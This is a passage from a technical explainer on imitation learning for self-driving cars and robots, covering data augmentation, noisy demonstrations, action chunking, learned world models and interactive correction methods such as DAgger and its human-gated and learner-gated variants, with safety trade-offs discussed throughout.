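If the van is one metre off centre on a straight road at 50 km/h, and the target point is 35 metres ahead, the formula gives an arc with a radius of 613 metres. In an experiment that Pomerleau cites, people with the same displacement and speed steered along arcs with radii between 511 and 1,194 metres, so the invented label is close to what a driver would do.

The altered images also introduced a false cue. Shifting an image leaves a strip at the edge that was outside the camera's view. Pomerleau first filled it with the nearest visible piece of ground, which smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear indicated the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove poorly on real images, which have no smears. Filling the strip along the direction of travel, instead of sideways, reduced the steering error on 100 test images by 37%.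 Engineers at comma.ai had the same problem decades later, when flaws in their redrawn frames gave the policy information about its own position.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) applied the idea at NVIDIA with a larger network and about 72 hours of driving. Extra cameras on the left and right supplied two real off-centre views. Software generated the rest by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars and trees. The team labelled each off-centre view with steering that would bring the car back into place within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, that means one takeover roughly every five minutes.

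In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at the self-driving company Waymo, trained a network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that pure imitation still failed. On a narrow street, for example, the car got stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it when it could have edged past. The network's input was a drawing of the scene from above, with road users as boxes, so the researchers could move the car by redrawing its box. To create examples of recovery, they moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth path back to the recorded endpoint. They gave each invented path a tenth of the weight of a real one in training so that the network would not learn to swerve.

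Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept the invented paths that ran into other cars or off the road, because their recordings contained no collisions. The network predicts how likely the car is to occupy each patch of ground at each moment, and an added *collision loss* sums these probabilities over the patches that other road users occupy. This loss penalises collisions directly, whereas pure imitation signals that collisions are bad only through their absence from the recordings. To discourage copycat behaviour, Bansal and colleagues also hid the car's past positions in half of the examples. The finished system drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

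All these methods depend on an engineer knowing how the view and the correct action change when the vehicle moves. A little geometry is enough for staying in a lane, but merging into traffic would require knowing how other drivers respond. Bansal and colleagues expected that to require reinforcement learning with simulated traffic.

### Small disturbances during a demonstration

If nobody can calculate the right correction, the demonstrator can supply it. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands during the task, so the recordings include the demonstrator's responses to small errors. It tunes the noise to resemble the trained policy's errors. When people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter this way, it performed on average 62% better than with behaviour cloning.

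Safety also matters while the data is being collected. With a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's total reward by only 5%, whereas DAgger gave control to unfinished policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator. On a real robot, such policies could cause many falls.

The two systems that Simchowitz and colleagues used to prove that errors can grow exponentially show why a small disturbance helps so much. In every recording, the coordinate x was exactly zero, so the learner had to guess how to react when it wasn't. If noise pushes x to 0.1 while y is zero, the demonstrator responds with u = −0.14 in System 1 and u = +0.09 in System 2, so one disturbed step is enough to tell them apart. The learner doesn't need to measure the response precisely. In System 1, any reaction between −2.4x and −0.4x makes the error shrink, so a learner that estimates −1.2x instead of the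 correct −1.4x still removes 80% of the error at each step.

The theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues on spread-out demonstrations makes this general. It requires the demonstrator's states at each step to be spread over a region without gaps, with a probability density that changes only gradually from place to place. The demonstrator and the policy must both be deterministic and respond smoothly to the state, and the demonstrator must damp small disturbances. The system need not be stable when left alone. If the copying error is small enough, the extra cost of plain behaviour cloning is then at most

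K · T · (copying error + √p).

Copying error here means the typical distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, added up over the run. The constant K depends on the number of state dimensions, the smoothness of the policies and how strongly the demonstrator damps disturbances. The term p is the probability that the demonstrator is outside the region or very close to its edge. For a given copying error, the bound grows in proportion to T, not exponentially.

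The spread matters because copying error is an average over the states the demonstrator visits. If all of those states lie on a thin line, a policy can have a tiny average error and still make large errors a centimetre away from the line. If the density changes gradually, neighbouring states are almost as common in the data, so a large error there would raise the average. The theorem gives no guarantee far from the demonstrations, and K can be large for a robot with many joints.

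Real demonstrations rarely vary in every direction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* handles such cases by using the fact that a policy's errors affect the system through its actions, as injected noise does. Noise therefore pushes the system in the same directions as the policy's mistakes, and furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest. Errors that are hard to produce with noise also grow slowly, so the learner needs less data about them. For smooth systems that the demonstrator keeps stable, the paper proves that the squared distance from the demonstrator's path is at most proportional to T times the squared copying error.

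When noise is added to the demonstrator's actions, the recording should contain the intended action, not the noisy one the machine executes. In tests on a simulated running robot, training on the intended actions improved performance, while training on the noisy ones severely damaged it. The data should also include undisturbed runs, because noise pushes the demonstrator off the usual path, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs may never learn that path properly.

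With these precautions, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well on the running robot as DAgger and DART, which collect data repeatedly as the policy improves. The demonstrators in these experiments were trained networks. A person reacts late to a push, and the theorem does not account for that delay. The noise must also be safe to execute, which limits the size of the mistakes that can be practised this way in a real car.

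### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot policies now use *action chunking*, which changes the policy but not the demonstrations. The policy observes the state once, outputs the next several actions and executes them without observing the state again. This can help because errors compound through feedback. A policy that reacts wrongly to its own small error makes the error larger, then reacts wrongly to the larger error.

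The one-dimensional system x′ = 0.5x + u halves any error x at each step if no action is taken. Suppose the learner responds to an error with u = 0.7x. If it chooses one action at a time, the error grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step and roughly doubles after four. Suppose instead that it commits to four actions in advance, planned as if each would leave −0.2 times the previous error. For an initial error x, these actions are 0.7x, −0.14x, 0.028x and −0.0056x. The first is as wrong as before, but the rest are small, so the system's own stability shrinks the error to about 12% of its original size after four steps.

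Simchowitz and colleagues tried this on their difficult stable system. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better than plain behaviour cloning. The same kind of policy did better still when it executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions, and its error did not grow exponentially. Random noise worked better than all of these, so chunking limited the error in this system but did not make the learner a good copy of the demonstrator.

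The benefit of chunking comes from executing several actions in a row. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* tested this in a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool, varying how many actions the policy predicted and how many it executed before observing again. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while predicting more actions had only a small effect. The demonstrator had no memory and the policy saw the full state, so chunking was not compensating for hidden information. In other tasks it can also do that, for example by carrying a robot past a pause like the one in the drawer-opening task.

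The same paper proves that, in a system that is stable when left alone, a modest chunk length stops errors from compounding as the run gets longer. Robot arms that take a target position as their action are usually stable in this way. The simulated running robot is not, and chunking was disastrous for it.

Even in a stable system, a chunk delays the response to anything new. A car that carried out five actions a second, planned in chunks of eight, would drive for 1.6 seconds before it could respond to a new observation. At 50 km/h it would cover 22 metres in that time, which is too far if a child steps into the road.

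### Practising inside a learned simulator

Noise and shifted images let a policy practise recovering from small mistakes. But it has to see the results of its own actions to practise a long recovery or discover a better manoeuvre than anyone recorded. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulated scenes from more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. This reduced failures in the hardest test scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. comma.ai's simulator is itself a neural network, called a world model.

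Engineers fit such a model by supervised learning. The network learns to predict the next state from the state and action recorded at each step of a log. Engineers can then feed its predictions back in as inputs to generate a simulated run in which a policy can practise.

Reinforcement learning, however, searches for whatever scores well in the model, even when the high score comes from the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 manoeuvres are equally good, and the model's score for each is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-scoring manoeuvre will be overrated by about 2.5 points. Training repeats this selection, so the policy moves towards places where the model's scores are too high. If the simulated tyres grip too well on gravel, the policy will learn to take corners on gravel.

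Two methods published in 2020, MOPO and MOReL, penalise the policy for relying on uncertain predictions. Both train several networks on the same log. MOPO measures uncertainty by the spread that the networks predict around the next state, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward at every step. MOReL measures how far the networks' predictions differ, and ends the imagined run with a large penalty if the difference exceeds a threshold.

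The reason for a penalty follows the same lines as the two-car argument for behaviour cloning. Run one policy in the model and in the real world, from the same start. Let u_t be the probability that the model gets the next state wrong at step t. The chance that the two runs ever part is at most the expected sum of the u_t along the model's run, and parting can add at most R, the largest possible total cost of a run. Therefore

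J_real(π) ≤ J_model(π) + R · E_model[u₁ + … + u_T].

A policy that minimises the right-hand side has a guaranteed limit on its real cost. Suppose that cutting across the hard shoulder saves 3 units of cost in the model, but the model has a 5% chance of being wrong at each of the four steps. With R = 300, the penalty is 300 × 4 × 0.05 = 60, which is far more than the 3 units saved, so the shortcut isn't worth taking.

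Nobody knows u, and disagreement between networks is only a substitute for it. The guarantee holds only if the measured uncertainty is at least as large as the real error, and this condition can fail when networks trained on the same log make the same mistake.

#### Dreamer 4

The best demonstration of how far this approach can go is in the video game Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that found diamonds after learning only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find diamonds, gathering wood and making a series of better tools along the way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier agent in the same line also found diamonds, but it learned by playing the game itself for 100 million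 steps.

Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters. One network compresses each video frame, and another predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The model first learns to predict the recordings. It then also learns to predict the players' actions and whether they completed a task, which gives a cloned policy and a reward. Finally, the policy improves by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model, now fixed, generates from recorded starting scenes.

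Hafner and colleagues guard against an overoptimistic world model without using a penalty like those in MOPO and MOReL. During reinforcement learning, a term in the objective keeps the policy close to the cloned one. They also give the policy extra examples of successful play but train the world model's predictions only on an unselected sample, because a model trained on selected successes would predict success too often. For a similar reason, they withhold the task label from the world model. Recordings labelled "mine a diamond" tend to contain diamonds, so a model given the label might predict a diamond whatever the agent did.

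The agent played 1,000 hour-long games in new random worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A policy cloned from the same recordings, starting from a large pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The gain over cloning was larger for harder items, as one would expect if practice helps most when many steps have to go right. Practice in the model of the game also made the agent faster. Still, the agent failed to find diamonds in more than 99% of games, though such failures do no harm in Minecraft.

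In a separate test of the model itself, a person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulated game, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The person completed 5 in an earlier model, Oasis, which would fill in a large structure after the player had placed a few blocks. Such a model reproduces how recordings usually continue, regardless of what the player does, so a policy trained in it could learn to place a few blocks and rely on the model to add the rest. Dreamer 4 largely avoids this problem, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change over time.

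#### Learning from a robot's real failures

A learned model can also help a robot learn from its past failures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, trained models on videos of people, then adapted them to a robot using its own successes and failures. When the robot failed but could still recover, the system proposed several corrective movements, predicted where each would lead and how close the result would be to success, and added the best one to the training data. Across seven household tasks, including putting socks in a drawer, the average success rate rose from 40% to 81% without human corrections.

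That is a large gain on real hardware, and nobody had to demonstrate a recovery. But the robot had to fail first, which is acceptable when it only drops a sock. A car can't be allowed to hit a cyclist to gather data, so for driving the failures would have to be imagined.

### Events missing from the logs

Suppose that none of the driving logs contain black ice. Every network trained on them will predict that the car keeps its grip on an icy road, because the road looks wet. Since the networks agree, the penalties in MOPO and MOReL stay small, and a policy can practise for years on the road the networks simulate without skidding.

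When the networks do disagree, MOReL treats the situation as unfamiliar and ends the imagined run, with the same penalty whatever the policy might have done next. The policy sensibly learns to avoid unfamiliar situations but gets no practice at recovering from them. If a gust of wind or another driver puts it in one anyway, it has not learned to tell a good response from a bad one.

Engineers can use their own knowledge to fill some gaps in the recorded data if they think of the dangers in advance. Pomerleau's network rarely saw a passing car during its few minutes of training and could drive erratically when one appeared. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) modelled how such rare events look and added them to the training data. After training on two miles of highway, the network drove 21.2 miles. The collision loss in ChauffeurNet also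 uses engineers' knowledge, since detecting that two boxes overlap takes only geometry.

Video without recorded actions may fill other gaps. Hafner and colleagues tested this with two regions of Minecraft, the Nether and the End, which look very different from the ordinary world. They trained a model on video from all three, but included the players' actions only for the ordinary world. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, it scored 76% and 80% on two measures of image accuracy in the Nether and the End. Much of what it had learned about the controls carried over to regions for which it had only video. When the training data contained no video of the Nether, the model's predictions there were poor.

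By analogy, dashcam footage of skids and crashes might teach a driving model something about them even without a record of the steering. The Minecraft result supports this only modestly, because the test compared images over 16 frames, less than a second of play. A model could score well by moving the view correctly while wrongly predicting what happens when the player steps into lava.

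## How much does it help if a human corrects the learner as it acts?

Engineers can simulate only the dangers they think of or find in their logs. A policy in use runs into others, because its mistakes lead it into situations that nobody planned for. In *interactive imitation*, a demonstrator labels or corrects the states that the learner reaches, so the training data come to include those situations. However, the learner has to enter a dangerous situation before the demonstrator can respond to it, and some methods require this far more often than others.

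### Labelling the states the learner reached

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and behaviour cloning on these recordings produces a first policy.
2. The current policy performs the task while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
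4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the earlier data.
5. Training on the whole collection produces the next policy, and the process returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the traffic light example, one minute of driving by the copycat policy adds 150 steps at a green light, all labelled "go". Across that run and the original recording, repeating the last action is now wrong at 151 of 600 steps, so its accuracy falls from 99.7% to about 75%. A rule that depends on the light fits the data far better.

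Early policies can spend whole runs in states that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the demonstrator choose the action at some randomly selected steps, and they reduce the share of these steps each round.

#### The guarantee

In the T²ε bound, ε was the copying error in the demonstrator's states. For DAgger, ε is the average probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the states *the policy itself* reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards and finishes the run. Ross and colleagues prove that

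J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

This follows from comparing drives in which the policy chooses the first t actions and the demonstrator chooses the rest. With t = 0 the demonstrator drives throughout, and with t = T the policy does. Each time t goes up by one, the policy takes over one more action from the demonstrator, in a state that the policy reached. The expected cost stays the same if the two agree on that action and rises by at most u if they disagree. The probabilities of disagreement add up to Tε over the run, so the total rise is at most uTε.

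Correction removes the extra factor of T only where the demonstrator can recover from a mistake. Suppose T = 300 and ε = 0.001. On an ordinary road, a wrong turn of the wheel might put the car over the line for two steps before the demonstrator brings it back, so u = 2 and the policy spends at most 0.6 extra steps outside its lane. On a cliff road, the same wrong turn can send the car over the edge, and the demonstrator can't bring it back in any of the remaining steps. Then u can be as large as 300, and the bound is 90 steps, the same as T²ε.

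A learner that leaves the lane and stays out can still perform badly when u is small, because it disagrees with the demonstrator at every later step, which makes its own ε large. DAgger has to reduce this ε, which is hard because the states the learner visits change whenever its policy does.

Ross and colleagues solve this with a result from online learning, the study of predictors that must keep adapting to new data. A *no-regret* method's average error over many rounds comes to match or beat that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In DAgger, the error in each round is the current policy's error in the states it visits. If the average over all rounds is small, at least one of the policies must have a small error in the states it visits. With plenty of data in each round, the number of rounds needed to produce such a policy grows roughly in proportion to uT.

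The guarantee covers the policy produced at the end of training and does not limit what earlier policies do while they collect data. It is also useful only if some candidate policy can match the demonstrator on all the collected states. A policy without memory cannot do that in the drawer-opening task, no matter how many labels it gets.

#### The first tests

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with simple linear models in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person supplied the correct steering for each image on a track that floats in space. When the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

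In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario had no example of what to do when right against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger collected data from those moments, and Mario learned to get free. He then travelled an average of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Letting the planner control Mario for a shrinking share of steps raised the average slightly, to 3,030, perhaps because the planner freed him during the early rounds and so produced more varied data.

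In both games, any mistake could be fixed by resetting the kart or starting a new stage. The experiments show that labelling the correct action in states the learner reaches itself teaches it to recover, but in a real car the danger would have come in the first few laps.

### Some errors matter more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the demonstrator equally. A policy that disagrees at three steps in 300, leaving its lane for one step each time, therefore scores worse than a policy that disagrees only once, at step 100, when it steers over a cliff. Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that going over the cliff can even make copying easier, because the demonstrator's answer from then on is always to go straight ahead.

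Their remedy is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which learns from the cost of each action. The current policy runs until a randomly chosen step. The learner then tries some action, and the demonstrator takes over until the end of the run. The cost from that step onwards, called the *cost-to-go*, becomes the label for the action. The learner then trains a policy to pick actions with a low cost-to-go. In the example, the three small errors add 3 to the cost and the single large one adds about 200, so the ranking reverses in favour of the small errors.

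The guarantee uses the actual cost of the policy's errors instead of the worst case u. After many rounds of no-regret learning, the extra cost is at most T times the average excess cost-to-go of the best candidate policy on the collected data. A policy can therefore make any number of harmless errors, provided it avoids the ones that add a lot of cost.

Taken literally, AggreVaTe learns how bad a disastrous action is by taking it, for example by driving off a cliff. Each run also yields only one label, and trying actions uniformly at random, which Ross and Bagnell call simple but inefficient, means trying the terrible ones too. However, the demonstrator can estimate an action's cost without the learner taking it, and Ross and Bagnell say that even a crude estimate, such as "very expensive", may improve the policy. This seems to be the only acceptable version when the harm is irreversible,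 and it depends on a person knowing in advance which actions are disastrous.

AggreVaTe can also teach the learner to choose a route it can't drive safely, because its labels are based on an expert finishing the run, while in use the learner has to finish it alone. Suppose a short route runs along a narrow road with a drop on each side, and a longer route avoids it. The demonstrator drives the narrow road well, so its cost-to-go is low and the learner heads for that road. If no policy the learner can represent can stay on the road, the learner eventually falls off, although it could have driven the longer route safely.

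### Who decides when to take over?

Step 3 of DAgger is hard for people because drivers rely on feeling the car respond, and someone who labels steering while the policy drives is turning a wheel that doesn't control the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that the version with shared control has a related problem: because control passes back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late and people overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they make an aircraft oscillate. In their driving simulator, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. They suspect that the human labels were getting worse.

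#### The human decides

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes full control, steers back to safety and hands control back. Only the human's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data, so every label comes from someone who was driving at the time.

Kelly and colleagues tested human correction on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. A safety driver sat in the car while a second person did the teaching. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then added up to 10,000 more. In the final test, the policy trained by cloning alone had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger had no collisions and stayed on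 the road.

These numbers measure harm, or what would have been harm, which is rare in this literature. But the collision rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. A policy that drives one kilometre without a collision could easily have a true rate of one or two collisions per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing, not as proof.

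HG-DAgger relies on the human reacting quickly. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres while a person takes one second to react, and a person who misjudges the moment cannot try again. Kelly and colleagues accept that the method is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly recognise danger and respond.

#### What silence means

HG-DAgger discards the data from periods when the human leaves the policy alone, but Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) learn from it in *Learning from Interventions*. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, treats a state and action as good enough if the human does not intervene. When the human takes over, it treats the state as already bad and the recovery that follows as nearly optimal. The learner turns these judgements into constraints on its estimate of each action's value, so it can learn that the middle of the track is better than the edge, as well as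 how to return from the edge. In a driving task, on a real vehicle and in simulation, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of human control, about one minute in all.

Treating silence as approval is an efficient use of a supervisor's time, provided that the supervisor does approve and hasn't just failed to notice a problem yet. If the supervisor takes one second to react and the learner takes five steps a second, the last five steps before each takeover look approved even though they led to the danger. If the supervisor stops paying attention, every step looks approved. Silence also doesn't record near misses that the supervisor chose to tolerate. Spencer and colleagues say that letting the human decide when to intervene reduces the need for alertness but does not remove it.

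#### The learner decides

Watching a learner is tiring, and one person can watch only a limited number of machines. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that DAgger's constant labelling easily exhausts a human driver. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict when the policy's steering will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold. When it predicts a large difference, the demonstrator drives, and the method adds only those states to the training data. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the demonstrator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger, and its policy completed more laps without a crash and suffered less damage.

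A difference in steering is an imperfect sign of danger, because a small difference can be fatal beside a lorry and a large one may not matter on an empty road. SafeDAgger's prediction also ignores braking.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) hands control to a human when a state is novel or risky. A state is *novel* if several networks trained on the demonstrations output different actions for it, and *risky* if the estimated chance of completing the task from there is low. Risk matters because a familiar state can still be difficult, such as when a robot is lowering a ring over a peg. The human then keeps control until the policy's actions closely match theirs and the estimated risk falls below a stricter threshold, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

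Hoque and colleagues compared methods on the ring-and-peg task in simulation. After training, each policy worked alone in 100 trials.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Learner | 24 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | Learner | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | Learner | 49 |
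| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger used about twice as many human actions per successful training run as HG-DAgger, so better timing may not explain the whole gain. It interrupted the human less often but kept them in control for longer each time.

Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger, in which the learner asks for help, participants played a card-matching game until a robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched the robots throughout, but the robots still completed fewer tasks per session (5.1) than under ThriftyDAgger (9.2). The robots completed 3.0 tasks per session under SafeDAgger, which interrupted people 22 times per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger. People also reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with ThriftyDAgger.

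This design raises two safety concerns. First, the engineer limits how often the robot may ask for help, to 1% of steps in these experiments, and the software picks thresholds that only about the top 1% of past states exceed. The limit is based on how busy the human is rather than how dangerous the task is, so if 5% of states are dangerous, the robot will pass through most of them without asking. Second, "risk" here means the risk of not finishing the task, so a robot that reliably reaches its goal by knocking over a glass would score as low risk.

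Some robots also cannot wait for an answer. The simulated robots stood idle for an average of 26 steps under ThriftyDAgger, partly because several could need help at the same time. Waiting is harmless when the task is to put a ring on a peg, but a car in the fast lane cannot stop and wait. And if nobody watches between requests, the learner can infer nothing from the supervisor's silence.

### Does correction save the demonstrator's time?

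Correcting a learner as it acts is harder to organise than recording demonstrations. The log-loss analysis by Foster and colleagues implies that it does not generally reduce the human effort needed if the demonstrator labels whole runs. When the demonstrator is deterministic and is among the candidate policies, no interactive method given the same number of labelled runs can outperform behaviour cloning on every problem.

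Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, keep those assumptions but count labelled states instead of labelled runs. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the demonstrator for the right action there and updates the policy at once. After n labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

uT · log(|Π|/δ²) / n,

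where u is again the cost of one wrong action that the demonstrator then repairs, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies.

Suppose one such label is C times as expensive as one step of an ordinary demonstration. The money for n labels would buy Cn/T complete demonstrations. Behaviour cloning on those has an extra cost of at most about RT · log|Π| / (Cn), where R is the most that total cost can vary between runs. Dividing the bound for interaction by this one gives uC/R, so interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u.

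With T = 300 and a cost of up to 1 per step, R is 300. On the ordinary road, where u = 2, a label could take up to roughly 150 times as much effort as a demonstrated step before interaction lost its advantage. On the cliff road u is also 300, so R/u = 1, and the advantage disappears because a label never takes less effort than a demonstrated step. Both DAgger's guarantee and the effort saved by correction therefore depend on the demonstrator being able to repair the learner's mistakes at low cost.

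The two results are compatible because labelling a whole run delays learning. The demonstrator answers T questions about one policy before that policy can change, and many of those answers concern mistakes that the first few answers would have fixed. Li and Zhang attribute a factor of T to this delay.

Li and Zhang tested the idea on four simulated bodies, with runs of 1,000 steps and trained networks as demonstrators. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier bodies. For a two-legged walker, interaction looked worthwhile even if each label took about three times as much effort. They also prove that a learner that starts from ordinary demonstrations and adds single labels later won't do much worse than it would with the better of the two sources alone.

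People may make mistakes on isolated questions that networks answer perfectly. Spencer and colleagues warn that answering sporadic requests in real time burdens people more than driving without interruption. Li and Zhang acknowledge that correcting a short stretch may take less effort than answering separately for every state in it. Their theorem therefore supports asking about fewer states, but it doesn't show whether a human should give those answers one at a time.

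### Correction on real robots in 2026

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues used human correction as a middle stage in training two-armed robots on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. They tested each policy 120 times, on two robots not used in training.

After training on demonstrations alone, the robots succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average. People then supervised several robots at once in the style of HG-DAgger, which raised the average to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues left out the first moments of each takeover, because people hesitate or move abruptly when they take control.

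Adding robots did not always improve this stage. As the fleet grew, success levelled off on two tasks and fell on stool assembly. Yu and colleagues suggest limited human attention as one possible reason.

In the last stage, the robots learned from their own successful runs, without new demonstrations or corrections. When a run failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched the successful runs for similar moments. It then gave them more weight in training. It never copied actions from failed runs. The average rose to 97.3%. For phone packing, with 96 robots, the figure rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, compared with about 75% for people operating the robots by remote control.

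A fleet can learn a recovery in this way only if some robot has already managed one. With eight robots instead of 96, this stage made phone packing worse, perhaps because a small fleet has too few successes that resemble its failures.

People were still present to judge whether each run had succeeded, reset the scene and watch over the robots' safety. Yu and colleagues measure reliability by task success, so a charger left in the wrong slot and a phone dropped on the floor would both count simply as failures. They also logged 30 faults during one day with 96 robots, but these were equipment faults, such as lost network connections and failed sensors. A rise to 98.3% therefore means that fewer runs failed, but we can't tell from it how much harm the remaining failures could do.

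#### Corrections without a robot

*SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) removes the robot from the correction stage. A person performs the task with two handheld grippers that carry cameras and have the same design as the robot's. Meanwhile, the policy receives the images and predicts what it would do, but its predictions are not carried out. The software marks places where the person's movements differ enough from ten sampled predictions as weak spots for the policy. A headset shows the person the policy's predicted paths and the marked places, so that they can demonstrate corrections nearby.

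Xu and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger on a cube-stacking task with a real robot. They gave credit for each milestone in the task, up to a total score of 1.

| Rounds of correction | SteerUMI | HG-DAgger on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.94 | Not run |
| Total collection time | 410 minutes | 460 minutes |

The learner improved more per round with data from the real robot than with data from a person holding the grippers, as the theory would suggest. DAgger's guarantee depends on labels in the states the learner reaches, and a person holding the grippers mostly reaches the states that their own actions lead to. SteerUMI made up for this with quicker rounds.

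Corrections helped only with the guidance in the headset. When people corrected the policy as they saw fit, success at folding clothes fell from 80% to 40% after one more round, and success at stacking cubes fell from 40% to 15%. With guidance, success rose to 90% and 55%. Xu and colleagues think the unguided corrections pulled the policy too far from what it already did well. It is worth testing again after every round, because even a correction that is right can make the trained policy worse.

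Those tests still take place on a robot. They measure how far the robot gets through a task and whether it succeeds, but not what it might damage on the way. For a car, the equivalent would be to have a person drive while the policy only predicts. This would reveal disagreements between them without danger, but not what the policy does after its own first mistake.

### How many real mistakes does each method need?

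| Method | Who acts during data collection | What has to happen before the learner gets new data |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The learner, from the second round | It makes mistakes and carries on after them |
| AggreVaTe | The learner, then the demonstrator | One run per label, with actions tried deliberately |
| STAGGER | The learner | One run per label |
| HG-DAgger, Expert Intervention Learning | The learner, until the human takes over | A mistake that the human can still repair |
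| SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger | The learner, until it hands over | A predicted mistake; the learner makes unpredicted ones unassisted |
| Learning from a fleet's own successes | The learner | Successful runs to copy, with failures to guide the choice |
| SteerUMI | A human with handheld grippers | A disagreement, with no robot moving |

Saving human effort can mean taking more risk. To collect 1,000 labels, STAGGER runs unfinished policies 1,000 times. Behaviour cloning gets as many labels from a single 1,000-step demonstration, during which the learner doesn't act. The extra runs matter little in a simulator, but on a road any of them could end in a crash.

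The 96 robots in the fleet study completed 9,834 runs on the day that Yu and colleagues describe in detail. If their success rate that day was between the starting 79.2% and the final 98.3%, they failed between about 160 and 2,000 times. So many failures are acceptable when packing phones but would be wholly unacceptable in driving or surgery.

Human takeovers reduce the harm from the learner's mistakes by turning crashes into near misses, but they work less well as the policy improves and mistakes become rarer. A supervisor would have to watch the hypothetical swerving policy from the first section for about seventeen hours, on average, to get one chance to correct it, and would then have perhaps a second to act.

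## Can logged data teach an agent to do better than the people who produced it?

Cloning and correction both treat the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Many organisations have records of ordinary work, good and bad, with some measure of how it turned out. A hospital, for example, records which treatments its patients received and how they fared. Offline reinforcement learning uses these measures to look for a policy that earns more reward than the behaviour policy, without any new trials. The behaviour policy is the mixture of people or programs that produced the log. Offline methods use rewards instead of costs, so higher is better.

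### How value travels back through a log

Suppose a delivery firm has logged two drives. One driver leaves the depot, reaches a roundabout and takes the left exit into a dead end. Another driver starts elsewhere, reaches the same roundabout, takes the right exit and arrives at the customer, which earns a reward of 10. Neither driver went from the depot to the customer, but anyone who reads both records can work out the route.

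Q-learning finds it by calculation. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the policy is the best possible one, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

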